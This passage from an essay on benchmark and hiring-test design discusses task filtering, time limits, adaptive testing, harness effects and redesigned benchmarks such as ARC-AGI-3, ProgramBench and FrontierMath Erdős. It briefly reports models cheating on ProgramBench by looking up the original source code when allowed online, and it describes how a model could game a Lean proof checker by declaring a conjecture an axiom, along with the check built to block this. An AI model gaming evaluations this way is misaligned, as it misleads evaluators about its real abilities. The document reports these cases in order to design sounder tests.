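Goel would rather designers minimise the score a model can reach after someone has tried hard to raise it, with better prompts, a better harness or training on similar tasks. He doesn't consider a benchmark hard if a few lines of instructions are enough for a high score. Measuring that score takes more work than a single run, but it better predicts what will happen once developers start competing on the test. He credits Press with similar advice, which appears among the extra guidelines at the end of Press's post.

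Press is right that scores should start low on a benchmark meant to follow progress for years. But the designer should achieve this by choosing harder tasks, and should be able to explain why they are hard without citing a model's failure. Goel asks designers to work out how the tasks they kept differ from those they removed, because later gains will mostly come from models getting better at handling that difference. It may be something the designer wanted to measure, such as longer chains of reasoning, but if it is ambiguous wording, the benchmark will reward models for guessing what its author meant.

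### Filtering with fewer errors

Repeating runs is the protection against chance that takes the least effort, and the designer needs to repeat only the tasks that the model has failed so far. In the example with 1,000 tasks, four rounds take about 1,750 task runs instead of 4,000. The designer should then run the model once more on the surviving tasks and publish that score. If the designer also removes the tasks that the model solves in this last run, the score again comes from a run used for selection, and the model needs another fresh run.

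To reduce bias, a designer can filter with a model that won't appear in the comparison, such as an older one from another developer. An older model fails more easy tasks, so more of them get through. A designer can also filter with several models and keep the tasks that most of them fail, including some that one or two solve. The tasks that one or two models solve can separate models right away. A success also makes it likely that the task is solvable, although someone has to read the solution to make sure the model didn't use a shortcut. ezyang looks for a model or prompt that passes each task he adds, partly because this helps him find mistakes in his grading code.

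If no model passes a task, the designer needs a reference solution to show that the task can be solved. Bercovich, in *What Makes a Good Terminal Bench Task*, tells designers to run this solution themselves. But a task can still be flawed when its reference solution passes. Every task in SWE-bench Verified came with the original programmer's repair, yet many were flawed because their checks had been written for that repair and rejected other correct ones.

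An expert who solves the task without seeing the reference solution can expose such checks, because they will probably choose different names and methods. This safeguard takes the most work, so it makes sense to filter first and have experts solve only the remaining tasks. At three hours per task, having one expert attempt each task would take about 3,150 hours for the 1,050 tasks in the example that includes flawed ones, but only about 675 hours for the 225 that the model fails four times. An expert can also fail a sound task, so someone has to compare the failed attempt with the reference solution and decide whether the instructions made the required result clear.

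AI agents can reduce how much people have to read. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the automatic filter left 286 tasks for the engineers, 39% of the total. The engineers still found more broken tasks than the agents did. Neither the engineers nor the agents would have caught flaws that the filter missed, so it is worth having people check a random sample of the tasks it passed.

A designer can also keep a random sample of the tasks that the filter discarded. In the example, the model passes 680 tasks on its first run and fails 320. On a new run, it solves about 87% of the tasks it passed before and 27.5% of those it failed. Weighting these two rates by the size of each group gives 68%, the model's score on the whole draft. A sample of 100 discarded tasks is enough for a rough estimate. Running each new model on this sample as well as the filtered test shows how much of a gain on the filtered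 test also appears on the original mix of tasks.

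## Shortening a test: less time, fewer tasks, a later starting point

A designer can shorten a test by tightening the time limit, dropping some tasks, or starting test-takers after the part that models already solve. All three save time and money, but each weakens the test in a different way.

### A tighter time limit

Shortening a test usually takes more working time from people than from models, because people need longer to understand the problem. Hume estimates that candidates spend half of a two-hour test doing this before they start to improve anything. If they need that hour whatever the limit, cutting a test from four hours to two reduces their working time from three hours to one, a loss of two-thirds. A model reads the same material in minutes, so it loses only about half.

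The reading also makes it hard to steer a model. Hume decided against passing only the candidates who clearly beat Claude, partly because Claude works so fast that a candidate would always be catching up with what it had just done. The candidate's best strategy might be just to watch.

Results on a short test also depend more on luck. Hume originally allowed four hours because candidates wanted less risk of failing over one bug or misunderstanding. If the reading takes an hour, losing another hour to a bug uses up a third of the remaining time in a four-hour test, but all of it in a two-hour test.

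In METR's *RE-Bench* (2024), whether people or AI agents scored higher depended on the time limit. The test has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making a program for an AI chip run faster. The starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts and gave the same problems to agents built on leading models of the time, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With a total of 32 hours, split over several attempts of which only the best counted, they scored about twice as high as the best agent.

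In RE-Bench, some agents did best when they split their time into many 30-minute attempts. Models have since become better at using long runs. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) set 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. They ran six models at different limits, and all six scored higher with more time. On five of the tasks, they also compared one full-length run with two half-length runs, keeping whichever half-length run did better on the practice cases. The full-length run scored 5.7 points higher out of 100.

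Nobody seems to have repeated METR's timed comparison with the models of 2026, and Cole and colleagues tested no people, so it is unclear how long people now need to overtake a model. The indirect evidence varies with the kind of work. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes a research agent that enters past data-science competitions, where it can be ranked against the human contestants. Its stronger version reached an average percentile of 71.7 after three hours, 81.5 after 24 and 83.1 after 72. Contestants often have weeks, yet most never overtook the agent, while roughly the best sixth still ranked above it after its 72 hours.

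People seem to keep their lead longer in open-ended research. *ResearchGym* (2026) found that agents' gains on research tasks usually levelled off after about nine hours, because the agents then spent much of their effort on retries, debugging and similar experiments. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents several days for two projects. One agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never changed course again, although it had 110 hours left. The researchers who had originally worked on these questions rejected both agents' results.

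For work that is scored automatically, people now probably need far more than eight hours to overtake the best models, if they can do it at all. Few candidates would accept a hiring test that long. Extending the second version of Anthropic's test from two hours back to four would have given candidates more time to think, but it probably wouldn't have kept the test useful, since Claude Opus 4.5 also kept improving after two hours.

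A tight time limit can also make a test look harder than it is. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests how well AI agents write new tasks based on existing ones. When one model got 180 minutes instead of 45, its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541 overall, and from 0.06 to 0.44 on the group of tasks where it had done worst. Someone who saw only the 45-minute results would have greatly overestimated the benchmark's headroom.

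The time limit can also change which model ranks first. In OWE-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time. They were level at a quarter of the full time, and Fable led by 10 points at the full limit. A company that ran the short version to save money would pick the wrong model for long projects.

A time limit can affect a model's score even when the model finishes early. Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours to design the aircraft. It scored 14.3 points higher when told eight, although 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. The model seems to plan its work around the stated limit. Candidates can tell a model that it has more time than the test allows, so a designer trying out a two-hour test should also run the model with a stated limit of four hours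 and stop it after two.

A shorter time limit is safest when candidates work under supervision without AI, or when the job itself requires speed. It can also suit a test that people finish early, since the last hour then adds little.

### Fewer tasks

With fewer tasks, luck has more influence on the score. Psychologists measure this with reliability, the correlation they would expect between scores on two equivalent versions of a test. If a test has reliability r and its length changes by a factor n, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts

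new reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If a test with a reliability of 0.80 loses half its tasks, n is 0.5 and the new reliability is 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67. The table also shows how often the better of two randomly chosen test-takers would get the higher score, assuming that ability and measurement error are both normally distributed.

| Length of the test | Reliability | Pairs in the right order |
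|---|---|---|
| Double | 0.89 | 89% |
| Original | 0.80 | 85% |
| Half | 0.67 | 80% |
| A quarter | 0.50 | 75% |

Halving this test therefore puts about five more pairs in every hundred in the wrong order. That may be acceptable if an interview follows, but not if the score alone decides who gets the job.

The formula assumes that the remaining tasks are like the ones removed and that all error shrinks as tasks are added. Agent benchmarks often break the second assumption, because some models do better in one harness than in another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 22 benchmarks, reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular harness, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the models themselves. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the model reliabilities by at most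 0.097.

Suppose real differences between models have a variance of 1, the match between model and harness adds an error variance of 0.5 per harness, and chance adds an error variance of 10 divided by the number of runs. Reliability is the real variance divided by the total variance.

| Set-up | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, one harness | 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.2) | 0.59 |
| 25 tasks, one harness | 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.4) | 0.53 |
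| Unlimited tasks, one harness | 1 / (1 + 0.5) | 0.67 |
| 25 tasks, two harnesses | 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.2) | 0.69 |

Dropping half the tasks does little harm here, and using the saved runs to try a second harness more than offsets it. Estimates of the harness effect are rough because most of the benchmarks in the study were run in only two or three harnesses. Even so, a team that wants to compare models should try a second harness before adding more tasks.

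### Choosing which tasks to keep

A designer who keeps the most informative tasks can lose much less than the formula predicts. Suppose a model passes half of a test's tasks 50% of the time and the other half 95% of the time, and all tasks discriminate equally well. Dropping the easy half removes 16% of the information about that model, while dropping a random half removes about 50%.

In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) shortened existing benchmarks by keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts had passed, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. Across the paper's tests, the best selection methods gave rankings that correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with those from the full benchmarks. They were much worse at predicting scores, particularly for agents in an unfamiliar harness. A shortened benchmark can therefore be good enough for choosing between two agents,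 but not for estimating what either would score on the full benchmark.

The rule doesn't suit every benchmark. SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, had only four tasks in the 30–70% range. The pass rates also include results from weak and old agents, so the best models may pass nearly all the tasks that remain. A shortened test can also rank the top five poorly even when the correlation over the whole leaderboard is high.

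Adaptive testing, which Hofmann and colleagues recommend, chooses each question to suit the model's estimated ability. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, first used the results of more than 3,000 models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every question. Their system, ATLAS, starts a new model on a question of average difficulty. It then picks each question at random from the five most informative ones left, so that it doesn't rely too much on the same few. After at least 30 questions, it stops when the ability estimate is precise enough or when it reaches 500 questions.

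The precision comes from adding up the information of the questions asked:

standard error = 1 / √(total information)

If each question contributes information of 1, a standard error of 0.2 takes 25 questions and 0.1 takes 100. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions, so the length of the test depends largely on the standard error at which it stops.

On HellaSwag, ATLAS needed an average of 41 questions out of 5,600. Its ability estimates differed from those based on all the questions by 0.157 on average, on a scale where models range from about −3 to 3, compared with 0.240 for estimates from 100 random questions. The advantage was much smaller on WinoGrande, where the difference was 0.155 with 70 chosen questions and 0.167 with 100 random ones. ATLAS predicted the ordinary percentage score on the full benchmark about as well as the 100 random questions did, so for someone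 who needs only that percentage, its benefit is that it uses fewer questions.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* reports that adaptive testing cut the number of questions about a hundredfold on benchmarks where some questions separated strong models from weak ones much better than others did, but saved less where the questions were all similar. Adaptive testing is also a poor fit for most hiring tests, since a candidate who has two hours for a single task can't take a series of them. Candidates might also object to getting different questions from their competitors.

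### Why a selection gets out of date

A question that was informative about older models tells a designer little about newer ones if they nearly always pass it.

An adaptive test can switch to harder questions, but their difficulty is harder to estimate if few of the earlier models solved any of them. On ARC, a set of science questions, Li and colleagues estimated difficulties from models released before May 2024 and then tested later ones. The average error in estimated ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. The method still worked, but these models are now old, so the result is weak evidence of how well the questions would suit the models of 2026.

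The kinds of questions that are useful can also change. When Ai2 compared how well benchmarks separate models of different sizes, the easy science questions of ARC Easy were among the most useful for small models. HumanEval and MATH-500, which test programming and mathematics, were more useful for large ones. Newer models may also have different strengths and weaknesses from the models used to choose the questions, so a subset that once represented the whole benchmark may no longer do so.

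*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) chose a few benchmarks using older models' results and predicted newer models' scores on the rest. On one large collection of tests, one selection method seemed to predict the newer models best. Its lead disappeared when the researchers measured errors against the newer models' own average instead of the older models' average. Part of its apparent advantage had come from picking up a general shift in scores, which is of little help in telling the newer models apart.

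In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and concluded that a random sample can do about as well as a careful selection once models have become much more capable. They recommend testing each short version on newly released models and updating it when it no longer distinguishes between them. A team can check a short version by running it and the full benchmark on one or two new models and comparing the two sets of results.

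### A later starting point

A designer can also do the first part of the task for the test-takers, as Hume did when he started Anthropic's second test at the point where Claude Opus 4 began to struggle. In the tower-building test, if a model can reach 60 storeys, the company could give every candidate a 60-storey tower and ask them to build higher. Candidates then spend their time on the part where strong candidates can still do better than the model.

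But the test can no longer rank weaker candidates. Someone who would have built 40 storeys and someone who would have built 55 may both hand in the 60-storey tower unchanged. This matters little if candidates may use AI, because both could have submitted the model's tower anyway. It matters more if the company forbids AI or also wants to fill junior positions, where the difference between 40 and 55 storeys could be useful.

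The same can happen in a benchmark. OWE-Bench gives no credit for a result no better than the starting solution. Inkling, the weakest of the 14 models tested, made eight attempts at each task and never beat the starting solution on six of the 26. If the tasks started from better solutions, more models would score zero and the benchmark couldn't rank them.

Starting later also means that everyone has to understand work they didn't do. Optimized code is often harder to read than simple code, so the extra reading can use up much of the time the later start was meant to save. Cleaner starter code, which Hume also provided, can make this easier. Companies could send candidates a description of the problem a day early, though some candidates would use it to start on the solution.

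The finished part also limits what candidates can try. If the best way to build 120 storeys needs a different base, a candidate has to notice this and take down a tower that already works. That can be a good test of judgement, but it may also penalise candidates who assume they must keep what they were given. The instructions should therefore make clear that candidates may replace any of it.

A later start helps only until a new model gets past the point where the previous model got stuck. The new model is also given the completed early steps, so it doesn't need to repeat them. In Anthropic's case, the later start kept the test useful for several months.

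### What shortening saves and what it hides

For an employer, the clearest gain is that a shorter test is easier to schedule, which was Hume's reason for cutting Anthropic's test to two hours. It also takes less time from people who may not get the job, which should help keep their goodwill. Hume doesn't report how many candidates dropped out of either version, so the size of the effect on goodwill is unknown.

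A shorter time limit makes comparison runs with people much cheaper. METR's 71 attempts at eight hours each total 568 hours of expert work, which a two-hour limit would cut to 142. METR paid its experts about $1,900 per attempt on average, while an eight-hour agent run cost it about $120. But the shorter limit would also have hidden the lead that people had over agents at eight hours.

Model runs have become expensive as well. At list prices, an OWE-Bench attempt costs about $105 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $235 with GPT-6 Astra, so eight attempts at all 26 tasks cost about $22,000 and $49,000 respectively. On the cheaper benchmarks in Ndzomga's study, one run of one agent on the whole set typically costs about $800. His rule would reduce this to between $240 and $450 if the tasks it drops cost as much as those it keeps. A developer who tests a new version every week may save enough to repeat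 the runs or add a second harness.

These savings don't make a saturated test better at telling models apart. Suppose the best model passes 475 of 500 tasks and the fifth-best passes 460, and that both pass the same 400 easy ones. Dropping those 400 lowers the scores from 95% and 92% to 75% and 60%. The gap grows from 3 points to 15, but the models still differ by the same 15 tasks, so the evidence that one is better is no stronger. The best model also still fails the same 25 tasks. If most of those are flawed, the new test is as close to its real ceiling as the old one, despite the lower scores.

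Removing flawed tasks improves a test. Ling and colleagues call this repair, and distinguish it from compression, which tries to reproduce the old result with fewer tasks. A good compressed version of a saturated benchmark is therefore saturated too. A repaired version can give different scores and rankings, so the designer has to check it as a new benchmark. With the old results for each task, the designer can rescore earlier models on the remaining tasks without rerunning the models.

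## Redesigning a test: harder, longer, stranger or open-ended tasks

A shortened version of a saturated test is still saturated, so designers who want to rank the best models again have to change the tasks. They can make the tasks stranger or much larger, remove the upper limit on the score, use problems that nobody has solved, or keep supplying new questions. Recent public benchmarks include examples of each, and models caught up with one of the most carefully built of them in less than six months.

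### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's first set of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, stayed difficult for AI from 2019 to 2024. The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help. The first level is easy and teaches the basics, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The games use no words, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go", only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

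The foundation also wanted each game to differ from the others. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs, the games were probably too similar. The foundation ran programs that pressed keys at random for up to a million steps to rule out lucky wins.

Much of the effort went into testing people. The foundation brought 486 members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco and paid each $115 to $140 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for every game they solved. The fees alone must have come to at least $56,000. The bonus led a few participants to rush through the hard games to find easy ones, and the foundation had to exclude their sessions. Of 414 candidate games, 135 made it into the benchmark.

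Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who finished it by their number of actions and takes the middle one as the human baseline. If h is that number and a is the model's, then

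level score = (h / a)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, with weights from 1 to 5 in a five-level game. Suppose a model matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

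Squaring the ratio keeps early scores low. A model that finished every level but always took three times as many actions as the baseline would score only 11%. At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first with 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by July, according to The Decoder, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

### Why the same model also scored 99.9%

The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every model. The model can keep notes between moves but loses the rest of its reasoning. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

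ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores in both harnesses on the same 55 private games at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness mattered far more than the reasoning effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than models even after models learned to finish the games.

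Both figures are valid, but the 62.7% is the figure to compare with other models' scores in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, instead compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the standard harness. The 99.9% is the better guide to how much headroom is left, since people also remember their own reasoning between moves. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts such settings if they are available to every customer and weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3, but he acknowledges that different settings for different companies can make comparisons less fair.

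OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model saturates the benchmark. This is correct with the Provider Adapter, where scores at all six effort levels lie between 96.7% and 99.9%. Scores are still spread out with the standard harness, but they partly measure how well a model takes notes.

Early results suggested that the set-up understated what models could do. Before the launch, a harness built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. The foundation concluded that harnesses built around particular games don't work on new ones, which was reasonable for the Duke harness. But the 97.1% also showed that the model could play at least one game that it had seemed unable to play. In July, OpenAI tried two general settings, retained reasoning and compaction, on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled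 our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a public game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness. With the two settings, Sol solved all six levels.

OpenAI has since released another model (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), so 62.7% may no longer be the record. A separate competition on the website Kaggle requires systems to run without a network connection, for at most nine hours. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a score of 16.53 there. The games and conditions differ, so this score isn't comparable with Astra's, but it suggests that systems that must run offline still have room to improve on the benchmark.

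### Rebuilding whole programs

A designer can also keep the work familiar and make each task much larger. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a working program and its manual but not its source code. The model must write a new program that behaves the same way. MirrorCode, the Epoch AI benchmark that models partly solved before its release, has a similar design. ProgramBench's 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the video converter FFmpeg, and the median has 8,635 lines of code. The model works offline for up to six hours and can use any programming language.

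To grade the results, Yang and colleagues had an AI agent explore each original program and write tests of its behaviour, 248,853 in total. A task counts as solved only if the new program passes every test, and the median task has 770 tests. None of the nine models solved any task. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks.

Under this all-or-nothing scoring, even quite good work is likely to get a zero. If the tests were independent, a model that passed each one 99.9% of the time would fail a task with 770 tests more than half the time.

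Some of the models also used few of the 1,000 steps they were allowed. GPT-5.4 averaged 16 calls and $0.33 per task, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 475 calls and $27. Yang and colleagues used a deliberately simple harness and default settings for every model, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't show how much better GPT-5.4 would do if it were made to keep working. They tested these models in spring 2026, and stronger ones have come out since, so the 0% result is probably out of date.

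Once the automatic tests exist, grading takes little work, but they can't cover everything. For the PHP interpreter, they run only 61.6% of the lines in the original code, so a new program could pass them all and still get untested behavior wrong. The developers' own tests cover about as much, at 64.6%. Yang and colleagues also checked whether any test required an option missing from the documentation and found none.

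Cheating was harder to control. When the researchers allowed internet access, they flagged 20% to 36% of tasks for the three stronger models they tried, mostly because the model had looked up the source code. The nine AI judges used to detect this disagreed on about half of the tasks. Blocking the internet prevents lookups, but models can still reproduce code from their training data. They had probably seen much of this code in training, since half of the projects are more than 7.9 years old.

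Testing people on these tasks would cost far more than testing models. If a skilled programmer needs two weeks to rebuild a typical program and earns $100 an hour, one attempt at each of the 200 tasks would cost $1.6 million, compared with about $760 for Claude Opus 4.7. Designers of very large tasks will therefore usually have to skip the human baseline or collect one for only a few tasks. Human baselines are more affordable for shorter tasks, such as ARC-AGI-3 games, where an attempt costs about $13 per person before bonuses.

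### Scores without an upper limit

A score based on speed or cost can keep improving after every test-taker has finished the task. Anthropic's old take-home test still ranks models this way. Claude Opus 4 got the program down to 2,164 cycles and Claude Fable 5 got it down to 999. Both would have received full marks on a test that only required a correct program.

Capping scores can hide differences between strong models. *ARC-AGI-3* limits the credit for a single level to 115%, so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the score. (The published formula applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%.) No game can count for more than 100% either. Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than people on average, yet a later model that needed only half as many as Astra would get almost the same score. The foundation could still tell the two apart if it also published the action counts.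 Those counts can't keep falling indefinitely, because every level takes some minimum number of actions.

But people cost less than Astra. Its 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, roughly 20 times what the foundation paid a person to try one, including the bonus. The gap doesn't measure skill and will shrink as prices fall, but it matters to a company deciding whether to give the work to a model or a person.

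A hiring test stops being useful once candidates can match the best human result by having a model do the work, even if the test has an open-ended score. This happened at Anthropic.

### Problems nobody has solved

Models can't memorise a solution that doesn't exist yet, so Tom Adamczewski, who built MirrorCode, made a mathematics benchmark of unsolved problems with Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on the open problems that Paul Erdős posed or popularised. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026, looking for ones whose solutions would merit a paper in a leading journal. A model solves a conjecture by proving it true or false.

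Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. In the first run, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures (3%) and the other four models solved none. This isn't enough to show that Astra is better than any of the others, because its results differ from theirs on only two conjectures. If two equally good models differed on two conjectures, the same model would solve both half the time. A full run costs up to $20,400 per model, so repeating it to get a clearer ranking is expensive.

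Someone also has to check the proofs without an answer key. Another Epoch AI benchmark avoids proofs by choosing problems whose answer is an object a computer can check, such as a graph with certain properties. Most open problems don't have answers like this, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* calls the checking programs labour-intensive to write. The programs can also be wrong, and in July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their programs couldn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

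FrontierMath Erdős instead requires proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A model could try to cheat by declaring the conjecture an axiom or by changing a definition to make it trivially true. The checker therefore compares the submission with a trusted copy of the conjecture and allows only Lean's standard axioms. The main drawback is that a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, particularly if the argument relies on known results that are not yet in Lean's library. The scores may then underestimate the models' mathematical ability.

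Nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is. Adamczewski and Bloom admit that even a famous one might be solved with only a small change to an existing method. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. A single new idea about them might solve all seven and raise a model's score by ten points.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) appeared on 1 September. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs. Solutions from outside the official runs don't count towards any model's score, because they may have cost far more than $300 or involved help from mathematicians. Even so, a score of 3% had given little indication that a quarter of the problems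 would be solved within two months.

Once someone publishes a solution, later models may learn it in training. Epoch AI suggests leaving out problems solved before a model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest. If that excluded all 17 solved problems, only the 51 that no one has solved yet would remain, so most scores would probably be zero again.

### New questions at regular intervals

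A benchmark can also replace its questions before models can memorise them. The First Proof project does this in rounds, using problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but never published, so unlike the Erdős problems, each has a known solution. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the second round, four AI systems produced 39 submissions. Thirty experts graded them, with two or three reading each submission, so the round needed between 78 and 117 reviews, and each new system requires more.

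At least one submission received a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. The systems couldn't have memorised proofs that nobody had published, so this is good evidence of real ability. It also means the round left better systems little room to score higher, even though every problem was new. The top scores on LiveBench also ended up close together, despite its regular updates.

Writing new questions also doesn't prevent developers from training on similar ones. The ARC Prize Foundation kept the official test puzzles for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 private, but believes that models were trained on huge numbers of imitations, whether or not their developers intended this. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used 3 as the number for green while solving a puzzle, although the prompt had not mentioned the colour code. This shows that the model had learned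 the format, but it doesn't show how much that knowledge raised its score.

The foundation responded by making the private games in ARC-AGI-3 harder than the public ones and basing them on different rules. New tasks are easier to add to ProgramBench, because any project that produces a working program can become one. But the ProgramBench paper points out that the same method can produce training data, so developers can also make similar tasks to train their models on.

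A team that updates its questions also needs results from a few models on both the old and new sets to compare the scores.

### Novelty and realism

A strange task may be hard for models only because it is unlike the work the designer cares about. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the games in ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness, yet OpenAI reports that it had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. Its game score would have been a very poor guide to its usefulness to mathematicians. Hiring tests have the same problem. Hume deliberately gave up realism when he replaced Anthropic's take-home test with puzzles, and he regrets losing that realism.

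Defenders of such tests reply that coping with the unfamiliar is the ability worth testing. The ARC Prize Foundation defines intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, and a familiar task mostly shows what someone has already learned. The argument is somewhat persuasive in hiring, because if models do the routine work, people will spend more of their time on problems that nobody has seen before, such as a fault in a new chip. The foundation also points out that ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed low while models grew larger and rose only with the first reasoning models, which later proved useful for programming. However, this is only one success, and the people who made the test picked it out afterwards.

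How well a strange game predicts performance on other unfamiliar tasks depends largely on whether coping with the unfamiliar is one general ability. Someone who learns the game quickly may still be slow to understand an unfamiliar chip, because that also takes background knowledge. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that models, unlike people, reason well only in areas they know. If that is right, a game may predict different things for a model than for a person, so designers have to check its validity for each separately.

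An employer could test this reply with data on its own staff. It would give applicants a puzzle test and a realistic work sample. A year later, it would ask managers who haven't seen the scores to rate each new employee's routine and unfamiliar work separately. If the reply is right, the two tests together should predict the ratings better than the work sample alone, mainly for unfamiliar work. If the puzzle scores don't improve the predictions, the employer should drop the puzzles, even if models do badly on them.

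Such a study needs more people than most companies hire. It needs about 85 employees to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and more to show that adding a second test improves the prediction. The company would also have to hire some people with low puzzle scores to see how they perform on the job. To study models, researchers could give them real tools released after their training ended and check whether ARC-AGI-3 scores predict success with those tools better than ordinary programming scores do.

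Until someone collects such data, a realistic task with one invented part is the safer choice for hiring. Anthropic's original test, for example, involved ordinary optimization work on an imaginary chip. Models eventually solved it because the methods were familiar, but by then it had helped to hire dozens of engineers.

### Choosing between shortening and redesign

Redesigning a test is meant to restore its lost ability to distinguish stronger test-takers from weaker ones, whereas shortening saves time on a test that still works. Some designers need to do both. The second version of Anthropic's test, for example, had a shorter time limit and a later starting point, but also new features for candidates to find.

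| Choice | When it fits | Cost | Expected life | Effect on validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the test alone | Scores still spread out, or the test only has to show that old abilities remain | A trial with each new model | Until the gap between the best scores closes | None at first, but it falls if the tasks leak |
| Shorten it | Scores still spread out, but the test takes too long | A few days of comparison with the full version | Usually no longer than the original | Scores depend more on luck, and a tight time limit rewards speed |
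| Redesign it | The best scores cluster, or a model does as well as the best people | Weeks or months, plus trials with people | Less than six months for ARC-AGI-3, and none for Anthropic's rejected draft | Can rise or fall, so the designer needs new evidence |
| Do both | A model gets stuck at a late step, and test-takers have little time | A redesign plus a check of the shorter format | Several months for Anthropic's second version | The test no longer ranks weaker test-takers |

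Suppose the games company with the tower-building test has 60 applicants a year for senior jobs, and most now submit the model's 100-storey tower. Six of the company's programmers try the test with the model's help and reach between 100 and 103 storeys, so the company can't keep the test as it is. A shorter time limit won't help either, because the model needs only twenty minutes. The company then tries starting the test from the finished 100-storey tower. When told only that 130 storeys are possible, the model reaches 128, so this version would fail too.

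Next, the company adds wind to the simulator. Its games include weather, so the task is still close to the job. The model now gets stuck at 70 storeys, even with more time, a better harness and weak hints. The six programmers reach between 75 and 110 in three hours. When the company cuts the limit to two hours, they reach only 72 to 85, because they spend much of the first hour reading the code. The company then gives them the model's 70-storey tower and a clear explanation of how it works. With these, they reach between 78 and 108 in two hours.

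The company chooses this last version, which combines a redesign with a later start and a shorter time limit. It can no longer distinguish between applicants who would have stopped below 70 storeys, but it wouldn't hire them for a senior job anyway. Six people are too few to show that the scores predict good work, so the company keeps the results to compare with later performance.

The new version took 120 hours to build and try out. If it lasts a year, that is two hours per applicant. If a new model solves it after six months, that becomes four hours per applicant, as much time as having two engineers interview each applicant for two hours.

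## Interviews when candidates have AI: forbid it, allow it or watch it being used

Even with a new test that the model can't solve, the games company has to tell candidates whether they may use AI. The best rule depends partly on how many candidates the model outscores and how many people the company wants to hire.

### When anyone can submit the model's answer

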